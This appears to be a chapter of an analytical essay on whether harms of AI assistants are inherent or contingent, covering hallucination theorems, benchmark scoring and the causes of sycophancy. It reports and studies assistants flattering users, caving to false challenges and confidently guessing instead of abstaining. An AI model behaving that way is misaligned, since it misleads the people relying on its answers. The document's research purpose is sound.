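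Feenberg himself argues that designs reflect the interests of the people who shaped them, but that other people can later revise them. Steamboat boilers, one of his examples, exploded for decades while owners resisted the cost of making them safer, until Congress imposed safety rules in 1852. Engineers then came to see safety as part of what makes a boiler properly built, rather than as an expensive extra.

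Feenberg's argument is a good reason to be suspicious when someone calls a harm inherent. The design people adopted can look like the only possible one because few remember the alternatives. But we can't use his argument to predict which features will be hard to redesign. If Winner is right about the bomb, for example, no safety rule would let a country leave its launch decisions to an open meeting.

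### Applying Winner to AI

Recent writers have applied both halves of Winner's essay to AI. In *Artificial Intentions*, Keymolen and van der Haak (2026) argue that AI in government is inherently political. In their view, its need for data, expertise and infrastructure requires a new governance structure and attracts partnerships with private companies, which can then gain power over public services. The first effect corresponds to Winner's strong claim and the second to his weak claim. Any large model needs data and processors, but a ministry buys them from a company because it lacks the money or staff to do the work itself. A government with its own data centers and engineers could avoid much of this dependence on companies.

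Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, think the comparison with bridges does not hold for social media. A bridge can exclude people consistently because it stays the same, whereas a recommendation algorithm keeps adjusting to what its users do. Assistants fall in between. Their weights typically stay fixed between updates, but updates can be frequent, and memory can change how an assistant treats the same person from day to day. A claim about "ChatGPT" could therefore be true in March and false in May, so calling a harm inherent has to mean that it persists across updates.

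Williams (2026), in *On Bullshit Engines' Politics*, writes that nobody can remove hallucinations from transformers, the type of neural network behind current chatbots, because these models always produce whatever text is most likely to be accepted, whether or not it is true. Williams also writes that neither AI nor its present forms are inevitable. The two claims are consistent because the first is about transformers and the second is about AI in general.

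However, the argument about transformers doesn't show why the way a model produces text must make some of that text false. A thermometer has no concern for the truth either, but it is usually right. Williams accepts that developers can reduce the number of falsehoods, so the claim is only that the rate will never reach zero. "Transformer" also names an architecture that developers can train on many objectives. The mathematical theorems about hallucination have more explicit assumptions.

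### Naming the technology

The phrase "AI assistant" can refer to at least three technologies. One is a next-token predictor, a model trained only to predict text. Another is a preference-trained assistant, which has also been trained with preference optimization. A third is a commercial chatbot, a product that a company runs on its own servers and has to fund.

Suppose a translator organizes her work around an assistant and the operator then shuts it down. If she had the weights of a next-token predictor or a preference-trained assistant on her own computer, she could keep using them. She always risks losing access to a commercial chatbot, because even a well-meaning company can go bankrupt. This harm is therefore inherent to the commercial chatbot but contingent for the next-token predictor.

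We can write the claim that a harm is inherent to a technology K as

$$\min_{v\in V(K)} H(v) > h_0$$

Here V(K) is the set of workable versions of K. Each version v is a combination of training and deployment that fits the description, H(v) is how often it causes the harm, and h₀ is the highest rate people will accept. If h₀ is zero, inherent harms are easy to find and the label is not very informative. For example, every car carries some risk of a crash, so crashes would count as an inherent harm of cars even though some cars are much safer than others.

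A narrower description leaves fewer versions in V(K), so the minimum can only stay the same or rise. Someone can therefore make a harm seem inherent by describing the technology too narrowly, or contingent by describing it too broadly. "An assistant trained and instructed to flatter" inherently flatters, while almost nothing is inherent to "AI", which includes chess programs. A fair description names something people could choose to adopt or reject, and it doesn't mention the harm.

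A product is also easy to confuse with its components. A commercial chatbot contains a model that began as a next-token predictor, roughly as a car contains an engine, but the chatbot is not itself a kind of next-token predictor. Gasoline engines produce carbon monoxide, but a catalytic converter removes most of it before it leaves the car. Similarly, even if every next-token predictor makes a certain mistake, later training may remove the mistake or another part of the product may catch it. A proof about the predictor therefore doesn't automatically apply to the chatbot, and we can't infer from a fault in every chatbot that the predictor caused it.

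The boundary between a technology and its surroundings is partly a matter of choice. Radder (2009) points out that a technological system can only work in a suitable environment. A captain may be necessary for "a ship at sea" but not for "a ship". Likewise, the operator's need for income is part of a next-token predictor's environment, but the description "commercial chatbot" already includes it.

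### Four kinds of necessity

Someone who calls a harm inherent also has to explain why no workable version of the technology avoids it. The explanation can rest on four kinds of necessity, and each can fail for different reasons.

| Kind of necessity | Why every workable version causes the harm | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | It follows from the description of the technology | An error in the reasoning |
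| Statistical, given the objective | Any model that does well on this objective, with these data, will show it | A different objective or different data |
| Practical, given known methods | Nobody knows how to build a version without it | A new method |
| Economic, given competition | Harmless versions work, but their makers lose out to rivals | A law, a subsidy, or a change in costs or customers' tastes |

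Logically necessary claims are certain but rarely informative. For example, if an operator gives everyone the same fixed answer to a question, everyone will get the same answer.

Statistical necessity is more interesting. Suppose that 60% of the people in a model's training text who announce a new café get congratulations and 40% get a warning. If the model gives congratulations a probability of q, its average log-loss on these replies is

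$$\ell(q)=-0.6\log q-0.4\log(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest, at about 0.67, when the model assigns congratulations a probability q of 0.6. A model that assigned them only 10% would have a loss of 1.42. A next-token predictor that fits this text well must therefore assign them about 60%, and it will write them at that rate if the operator samples directly from its probabilities. But this rate is necessary only for that objective and that text. Preference optimization could move it in either direction, so the congratulations are contingent for a preference-trained assistant.

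Claims of practical necessity depend on what engineers know at the time, and Williams gives an example that should make people cautious about them. In 2022, critics proposed that AI companies put hidden marks in generated text so that others could identify it. The companies, which would have had to do this work, called it completely infeasible. It later emerged that OpenAI had a method that could identify its own text with 99.9% accuracy, unless a person had edited it heavily.

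A harm is economically necessary when a harmless version of the technology exists and works, but whoever sells it goes out of business. A steamboat owner who paid for a safer boiler might have lost customers to cheaper boats, whereas a law that applied to every owner removed that disadvantage. Winner tends to treat economic and practical necessity together, since the railroads in his discussion must run quickly and efficiently as well as safely. The two are worth separating because different evidence refutes them. One harmless version that works is enough to refute a claim of practical necessity, but it must also survive in the market to refute a claim of economic necessity.

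The four kinds are not listed in order of how long they last. A developer can avoid a statistical necessity by changing the objective and retraining for a few weeks, but competition may push companies in the same direction for decades.

### Inherent does not mean caused by the objective

Whether a harm comes from the training objective or from deployment does not determine whether it is inherent or contingent, though people often assume that training harms are inherent and deployment harms are contingent.

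If most raters prefer praise for the café plan and the developer optimizes for their preferences, the objective causes the resulting flattery. But the developer could recruit other raters, give them better instructions or reward candor directly. If one of these changes produces a useful assistant that flatters much less, flattery is a contingent harm of preference-trained assistants, even though training caused it.

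Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example is the opposite case. Any assistant that writes ordinary office emails for strangers will sometimes write one for a criminal, and no change to the training objective can give the model information about what someone will attach to the email. That harm is inherent to the technology as described, but it comes from deployment. An email scanner can block the message, so a harm that is inherent to the assistant may be avoidable in the larger system.

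Comparing two versions of a technology can refute the claim that a harm is inherent, because one workable version without the harm is enough. But it can't establish the claim, because there may always be a version nobody has tried. A proof can cover every version that meets its assumptions, including untried ones.

If a harm is inherent and equally frequent in every version of a technology, changing the training or the deployment does not change how often it occurs, so both differences in the counterfactual test are zero. The harm still has a cause, but to find it we have to compare using the technology with doing without it. Winner similarly wrote that the decisive choice about inherently political technologies is whether to adopt them at all. He thought later design choices could be equally critical for flexible technologies, but warned that this flexibility mostly disappears once people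 have invested money and formed habits around one design.

### The test applied to a tomato harvester

Winner's essay also has a good example for trying the test. From the late 1940s, researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cut tomato plants, shook off the fruit and, in later models, sorted it electronically. Harvesting by machine cost about five to seven dollars a ton less than picking by hand. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 to about 600, although production rose substantially. By the late 1970s, the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. The tomatoes also got worse, because breeders had to develop varieties tough enough to survive the shaking.

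These three harms need separate answers. If the technology is described as "a machine that harvests tomatoes with less labor", fewer hours of work per ton follow logically from the description. The loss of 32,000 jobs does not follow, because employment also depends on how many tons people buy. Whether the pickers ended up poor depended on what other work or compensation they could get.

The loss of flavor was at most a practical necessity. Breeders of the time had to give up some flavor to gain toughness, but a gentler machine or a better variety might have avoided the problem. Hand-picking also avoided the problem, but it is a different technology.

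The decline in the number of growers is the hardest to classify. Winner says that the machines, which cost more than $50,000 each, were compatible only with a highly concentrated form of tomato growing. If the reported savings leave out the purchase price, a grower would have had to harvest roughly 7,000 to 10,000 tons to recover it. That is a lot for a small farm, but ten farms sharing a machine would have needed only 700 to 1,000 tons each. Winner doesn't discuss shared ownership, which might have failed if all the farms' tomatoes ripened in the same week or if banks refused to lend to small growers. Unless sharing was bound to fail, mechanical harvesting did not strictly require the concentration, which was an economic result of this machine at this price.

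Nobody seems to have planned any of this. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, cleared the machine's developers of any wish to concentrate the industry. Lawyers for farm workers and others nevertheless sued the university to stop it from spending tax money on projects that benefited a few private interests. The university replied that this would mean ending all research with any potential practical use. Stopping such research makes the most sense if the harms are inherent to the machines. If the industry became concentrated for economic reasons, loans for shared harvesters might have kept more small growers in business, but they would not have helped the pickers.

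## False statements: what pretraining explains and what it does not

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucinations. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). The chatbots gave three different titles, all wrong, and dated them 2002, 2005 and 2007, though Kalai had finished in 2001.

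Of all the harms of AI assistants, false statements have come closest to being proved inherent. Of the two best-known results, one is about the pretraining objective and the other is about what any computer program can do. People often cite both as proving more than they do.

### From producing text to judging it

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of this work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compare the task of producing a valid statement with the task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. They prove that a pretrained model that would do badly at the second must also make mistakes at the first.

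Each text in a finite set of plausible texts is either valid (in V) or an error (in E). "I don't know" counts as valid. We assume that the training text contains no errors. The error rate, err, is the probability that the trained model produces a text from E.

Now set the model an is-it-valid test. Half of the items come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The model needs no extra training for this. We look up the probability that it gives each text and mark the text as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of items that this rule gets wrong. The theorem is

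$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The first correction term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The second, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the probability those texts have in the source.

The factor of two arises from both kinds of mistake the rule can make. Each error that the rule wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice as much. The rule can also wrongly reject valid texts. Suppose these make up a fifth of the source, and so a tenth of the test. A calibrated model must then also put about a fifth of its probability on texts below the threshold. Little of that can go to valid texts, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|,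 so the rest must go to errors.

A single birthday illustrates the formula. A model with no information about someone's birthday might give all 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is slightly below the threshold, so the rule rejects them all. It correctly rejects the errors but wrongly rejects the true date, which gives a misclassification rate of 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

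A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. If the source always states the date, "I don't know" has probability zero in the source and one in the model, so δ is 1 and the lower bound falls below zero.

The log-loss used in pretraining steers models away from this solution. If a model gives the texts above the threshold more or less total probability than they have in the source, rescaling their probabilities to correct the difference would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the absolute value of the loss's slope under this rescaling, so δ is zero once no such adjustment helps. Calibration in this sense doesn't require knowledge, since the model that gave every date the same probability was perfectly calibrated even though it was almost always wrong.

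### Facts that appear once

The theorem only bites when the is-it-valid test is hard. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from other words, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove a second result, based on the singleton rate, sr. This is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data. With N training examples and a probability of at least 99%,

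$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is then 20%. With 364 wrong dates per person, the second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third subtracts 1.5. A calibrated model must therefore hallucinate on at least 18% of birthday questions, if people ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them. This is how the paper gets its rule of thumb that if 20% of facts appear once, the model hallucinates at least about 20% of the time. The rule needs a lot of data. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term would be almost 12 points and the minimum hallucination rate would be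 under 8%.

The errors come from facts that never appear in the training data, rather than from singletons, which appear only once. Counting the singletons gives an estimate of how many facts are missing. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the animals a naturalist has recorded are the only specimen of their species, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is also about a fifth. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model that memorizes every answer in its training data, including those that appear once, and picks an answer at random when asked about anyone else. In the birthday example, its error rate would be at most 20.1%, so no general proof could raise the lower bound much further.

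Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't avoid this result. If people in the text admit ignorance in 30% of cases, a calibrated model will learn to do the same and will guess in the other 70%.

Other hallucinations have other causes. The bound is uninformative for the capitals of countries, which appear so often that the singleton rate is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Articles and books are also mentioned often, yet models are notorious for making up references. Kalai and colleagues suspect that networks store titles less reliably than a database would. Some models are also badly suited to a task. One that predicts each word from the previous two cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow "completely out of", so it will be wrong half the time if "she" and "he" are equally common. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably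 in part because it receives the word as tokens rather than letters. The reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one. Real training text also contains errors, which models can copy, and a model may repeat a falsehood because the user already believes it.

The pretraining objective makes hallucination about rare, arbitrary facts statistically unavoidable, but post-training changes the objective. The 2025 preprint reproduces OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. As proof, they describe a system that avoids hallucinating by answering a fixed set of questions from a database, doing sums with a calculator and otherwise replying "I don't know".

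### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

Assistants still hallucinate after post-training, and Kalai and colleagues think this is largely because of how developers grade them. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a model is 30% sure of an answer, meaning that it would be right on 30% of such questions, it scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If a wrong answer lost a point instead, guessing would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and abstaining would be better.

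If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses L points, a guess that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only when p is above L/(1 + L).

| Cost of an error | Confidence needed to answer | Value of a guess at 30% | Value of a guess at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

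Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply may earn 3 or 4 points and a fair reply containing hallucinations may earn 5 or 6.

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how a model's ranking can depend on the scoring rule. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each correct answer adds a point and each error subtracts one, it scores −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

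A leaderboard doesn't change any weights, but developers use such scores to choose data, algorithms and the model they release. This part of the argument is less secure than the theorem because it depends on how companies respond to public scores, which the paper doesn't measure. A company can also penalize errors in its own training rewards, whatever the leaderboards do. (Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which sets such rewards.)

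### Stating the scoring rule

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A prompt might state that a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one. A model could then guess in an exam and avoid guessing elsewhere, and developers could compare models without first agreeing on how bad an error is.

They tested the idea on SimpleQA with four leading models of early 2026. They added a safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares the two answers and abstains if they disagree. The table gives the average score without and then with the safeguard.

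| Model | Rule not stated, errors free | Rule not stated, errors cost 1 | Rule stated, errors free | Rule stated, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

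The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the safeguard lowers for every model. A team that judged the safeguard by accuracy would probably have dropped it, even though it cut GPT-5's errors from about 44% of questions to 14%. When the rule is stated, the safeguard improves every model's results under both scores.

The gain in the third column comes partly from the experiment's design. When errors carried no penalty, the researchers told the model to pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, which is a different safeguard. Telling the models the rule didn't make them cautious enough. When the penalty was three or nine points per error, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

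The experiment also left the weights alone, so it can't show what would happen if developers trained on such a rule. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, did train on one, with small open models and multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one earned −1, and "I don't know" earned an amount that they varied. With a reward of r for abstaining, answering pays only if the model's chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. These are the results for Qwen-3-4B, a model with about four billion weights:

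| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence needed to answer | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

This is close to an ideal counterfactual test, since only the objective changes. With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so in the first row abstaining never improves the expected score, and the model never abstained. In the last row, errors were almost three quarters lower than in the first, but the share of correct answers also fell by about 13 percentage points. The test set had only about a hundred questions, so these figures could easily be off by several points.

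The right reward for abstaining also depends on the model. Granite-3.3-2B, a smaller model that got fewer than half of the questions right, stopped answering altogether when the reward for abstaining was 0.3. On open-ended mathematics problems, however, it never abstained after training. It had almost never replied "I don't know" before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward.

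Some public leaderboards have begun to penalize errors. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, runs a benchmark of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its main index ranges from −100 to 100. It rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and does not penalize refusals, so a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. In the autumn of 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model. It answered 68% of questions correctly, but its index was 46. If the index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and left about 10% without a full answer, which means it gave a wrong answer to about two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right.

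Gemini 4 Carbon led the index with a score of 54. It was not among the three most accurate entries, the lowest of which answered 66% of the questions correctly, so by the same arithmetic it was wrong on at most 12% of them. The best models of late 2026 therefore still hallucinate on hard factual questions, at quite different rates.

### Whether any computer program must hallucinate

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a much broader claim. Their proof uses diagonalization, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. List every possible question as s₁, s₂ and so on, and every model of some general class, at every stage of its training, as h₁, h₂ and so on. Then define the correct answers, f, so that each one contradicts the model with the same number:

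$$f(s_i)\neq h_i(s_i)$$

Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to question i instead differs from the answers of all the first i models, each model is wrong infinitely often. The fifth model, for example, gets the fifth question and every later one wrong. More training doesn't help, because the list already includes every later stage of each model.

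The proof's weakness is that it defines the correct answers after the models, in order to contradict them. Real birthdays don't depend on what chatbots say. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), Bowen Xu adds that real questions and answers have a limited length, so there are only finitely many. In principle, a developer with enough data could cover them all.

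A model that makes infinitely many errors can still make them very rarely. Suppose people ask the first question half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. A model that gets every question after the twentieth wrong makes infinitely many errors, but a user will encounter one only about once in a million questions. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that enough good training data can push the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, even where the theorem about infinitely many errors holds. They assume nothing about how the answer to one question relates to the answer to another, so the model presumably needs to have seen almost everything that people are likely to ask. In practice, the result about facts that appear once is therefore more worrying than diagonalization,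 because it concerns questions that people do ask.

Some questions are hard even when they aren't designed to trick a model. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, use the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop running. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this correctly in every case, so any model that must answer yes or no will get infinitely many cases wrong. Their theorem does not cover models that can decline to answer.

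OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the preprint, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Xu and colleagues had already granted that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but they argued that a useful model has to answer some questions outside its training data, and that for any such model one can define a world in which it is wrong.

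Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, shows that a program that is never wrong must abstain on some questions that have a definite answer. The argument concerns formal systems that include ordinary arithmetic, which can prove some statements, refute others, and do neither with the rest. Suppose a program answered yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, and was free to reply "I don't know" to the rest. Its yes answers would separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, and logicians have known since the 1950s that no computer program can do this. Imamura notes that this is a worst-case result and doesn't predict how often a real assistant will be wrong. It also doesn't apply to simpler systems, such as arithmetic with addition only, where an algorithm can settle every question (though some would take impossibly long).

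Bowen Xu makes the same point about everyday use. If a system learns that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself, we expect it to work out 1 × 2 and would be annoyed by "I don't know". Answering new questions requires generalizing from old ones, and generalizations can fail, whether a system or a person makes them. Unless the acceptable error rate is zero, a developer has to decide how many correct answers to give up to avoid a wrong one. The small Qwen model lost roughly one correct answer for every two errors it avoided.

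### Indifference to truth

In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests a system that normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it. They use Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, and a bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. Bullshit is soft if the speaker is merely indifferent to the truth, and hard if he also tries to mislead people about his aims. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because its makers designed it to produce text that reads like human writing, not to report facts. The same process produces a chatbot's true and false sentences, so on this account the true ones are bullshit too.

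This is a fair description of the log-loss, but it fits post-training less well, because the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct. An assistant's behavior also varies with whether it can answer the question. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, gave ten open models answerable and unanswerable questions and measured how strongly each model leaned toward answering before it produced a word. If we pick one question of each kind at random, the lean is stronger for the answerable one about 81% of the time.

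The same study helps explain why models answer anyway. On average, the models leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced this tendency to a small set of components, typically about 5% of those in the model. Components in the earlier layers make an answer more likely, and later ones make it less likely, but often not by enough. The researchers then trained a small add-on to decide from these components whether the model should answer. Its decisions were correct 12 percentage points more often than the model's own tendency. At least some hallucinations therefore happen even though the model contains usable evidence that it should abstain.

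Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reply that responding to evidence is not the same as caring about the truth, and that a machine that cares about nothing remains a bullshitter however accurate it becomes. They may well be right, but then the label also fits an accurate thermometer. Their complaint applies more precisely to accuracy scoring, which distinguishes true answers from false ones but gives zero both to a wrong, made-up date and to an admission of not knowing the date. A penalty for errors would score the made-up date lower, without making the machine care about anything.

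### What deployment adds

The most obvious way for an operator to reduce false statements is to let the assistant search the web. None of the three chatbots did so when Kalai and colleagues asked about the dissertation. Suppose the café owner asks how late his city allows outdoor tables. If the rule appears in a single council document, the model may have seen it once or never, but a search can find it. Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem for individual models doesn't apply to systems that get outside information. However, some facts are not online, and a search may return passages that are poorly ranked or only loosely related to the question.

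Operators also decide, in effect, whether the assistant answers by default. People rarely state how sure they want it to be, so the standing instructions and the model's habits settle the matter. Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA again, this time with a note that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure. The share of wrong answers was as follows:

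| | No scoring rule | Told to guess |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 20.8% | 76.7% |
| o4-mini | 76.8% | 79.3% |

False statements can be a joint harm of training and deployment. An instruction to guess added 56 points to the error rate of GPT-5-mini and less than 3 to that of o4-mini. Either a model disposed to guess or an instruction to guess is enough by itself to bring the rate to about 77%. The models differ in more than their post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. An operator can also use instructions to reduce errors. In the experiment with four models, stating that errors would lose a point raised every model's penalized score, even without the safeguard.

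An interface could instead show the model's confidence with every answer. That only helps if the confidence is accurate. When Kalai and colleagues reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, most models had calibration errors above 70% on it. Even perfect calibration wouldn't prevent hallucinations, because a model could give a wrong answer every time and correctly report zero confidence. Kalai and colleagues suggest that it may be better to withhold the answer from people who ignore low confidence scores.

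Imamura cites experiments from 2024 in which many people preferred a false answer, stated confidently or without a warning, to an explicit admission of ignorance. A company that judges its assistant by customer satisfaction therefore has a reason to hide any uncertainty the model expresses.

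## Excessive agreement: base model, preference training or personalization

People who would rather hear a confident falsehood than "I don't know" may also dislike hearing that they are wrong. Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising the user when the situation calls for correction or qualification. Examples include the assistant that called the café plan well thought out, and one that answers a factual question correctly but apologizes for being wrong when the user replies, "I don't think that's right." Researchers have traced sycophancy to pretraining, to human raters and to the profiles that operators build of their users. They disagree partly because they have measured different behaviors and called them all sycophancy.

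### What human raters reward

The older explanation is that assistants flatter people because people reward flattery. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants reviewed the same argument more warmly if the user claimed to like it. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when users tentatively suggested a wrong answer. When a user challenged its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions.

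The developers trained all five assistants with human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in that kind of data. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, one of Anthropic's preference datasets, in terms of 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a statistical model to predict which response the rater had chosen. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters were also more likely to choose truthful responses.

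Raters may make some of their errors because they can't tell which reply is true, rather than because they like flattery. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues showed raters a user's misconception with two replies, one that corrected it and one that argued persuasively for it. The raters did not hold the misconception themselves and were not allowed to look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model behind Claude 2 showed a similar pattern, and on the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive false reply higher 45% of the time.

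Optimizing against that reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its reviews to the user's tastes and repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model for best-of-N sampling from a different model, that model repeated these mistakes less often. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so they concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed.

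### Conflicting results from base models

Early studies disagreed on whether base models are sycophantic, as *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) recounts. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. But OpenAI's base models showed little or no sycophancy when someone else ran one of the same tests on them.

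In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found excessive agreement in Google's larger PaLM base models, and more of it after instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning. Further fine-tuning on generated examples made all but the smallest model much less likely to endorse a wrong sum when the user believed it. The examples contained no mathematics, so the models had learned something more general than the answers to those sums.

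A larger comparison seemed to show that post-training was responsible. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave the base and post-trained versions of five models the same questions with and without a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer must be C. They counted how often a model that was right without the cue switched to the wrong answer the cue suggested. Llama 3.1's base model switched 11 times and its post-trained version about 5,950 times. In four of the five families, the base model's count was less than 4% of the post-trained version's.

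Qwen2.5 was the exception. Its base model followed the cues 5,580 times, more often than the post-trained version. Gupta and colleagues point out that Qwen's developers had used earlier post-trained models to filter the pretraining text and write some of it, but could not test whether this was the reason. If it was, the base model had already learned assistant behavior from its pretraining text, and comparing it with the post-trained version would not isolate the effect of post-training.

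### When optimization raises agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out the conditions under which preference optimization makes a model more sycophantic. Their starting point is the exact solution to the optimization problem, in which each response's probability is proportional to its old probability times e^{r/β}. It is convenient to write k for 1/β, so that a larger k means stronger pressure to earn reward. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the user's mistaken claim and 0 if it corrects the claim. The share of agreeing responses then changes by

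$$P_{\text{after}}(A=1)-P_{\text{before}}(A=1)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\,e^{kr}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{kr}\big]}$$

The covariance and the average on the right both describe the model before optimization. The average is always positive, so optimization makes agreement more common exactly when agreement is positively correlated with the exponentiated reward, e^{kr}, and rarer when the correlation is negative.

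With only two kinds of response, the formula is easy to use. Let p be the share that agree before optimization, m₁ the average of e^{kr} among the responses that agree, and m₀ the average among those that correct. The new share is

$$p'=\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Suppose 30% of responses agree at first, and every agreeing response earns one more unit of reward than every correction. At a pressure of 1, m₁ is e (about 2.72) and m₀ is 1. The share that agrees rises to 0.3 × 2.72 / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7), which is 54%. If corrections earn the extra unit instead, the share falls to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 2.72), which is 14%.

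| Pressure k | Agreement earns one extra unit | Correction earns one extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no optimization) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 54% | 14% |
| 2 | 76% | 5% |

The same form of objective can therefore cause or correct sycophancy, depending on what the reward model learned. The effect also depends on the starting model, because optimization has little agreement to amplify if the model already answers a question firmly and correctly. If only 1% of responses agree at first, an extra unit of reward for agreement at a pressure of 1 raises that share to just 2.7%.

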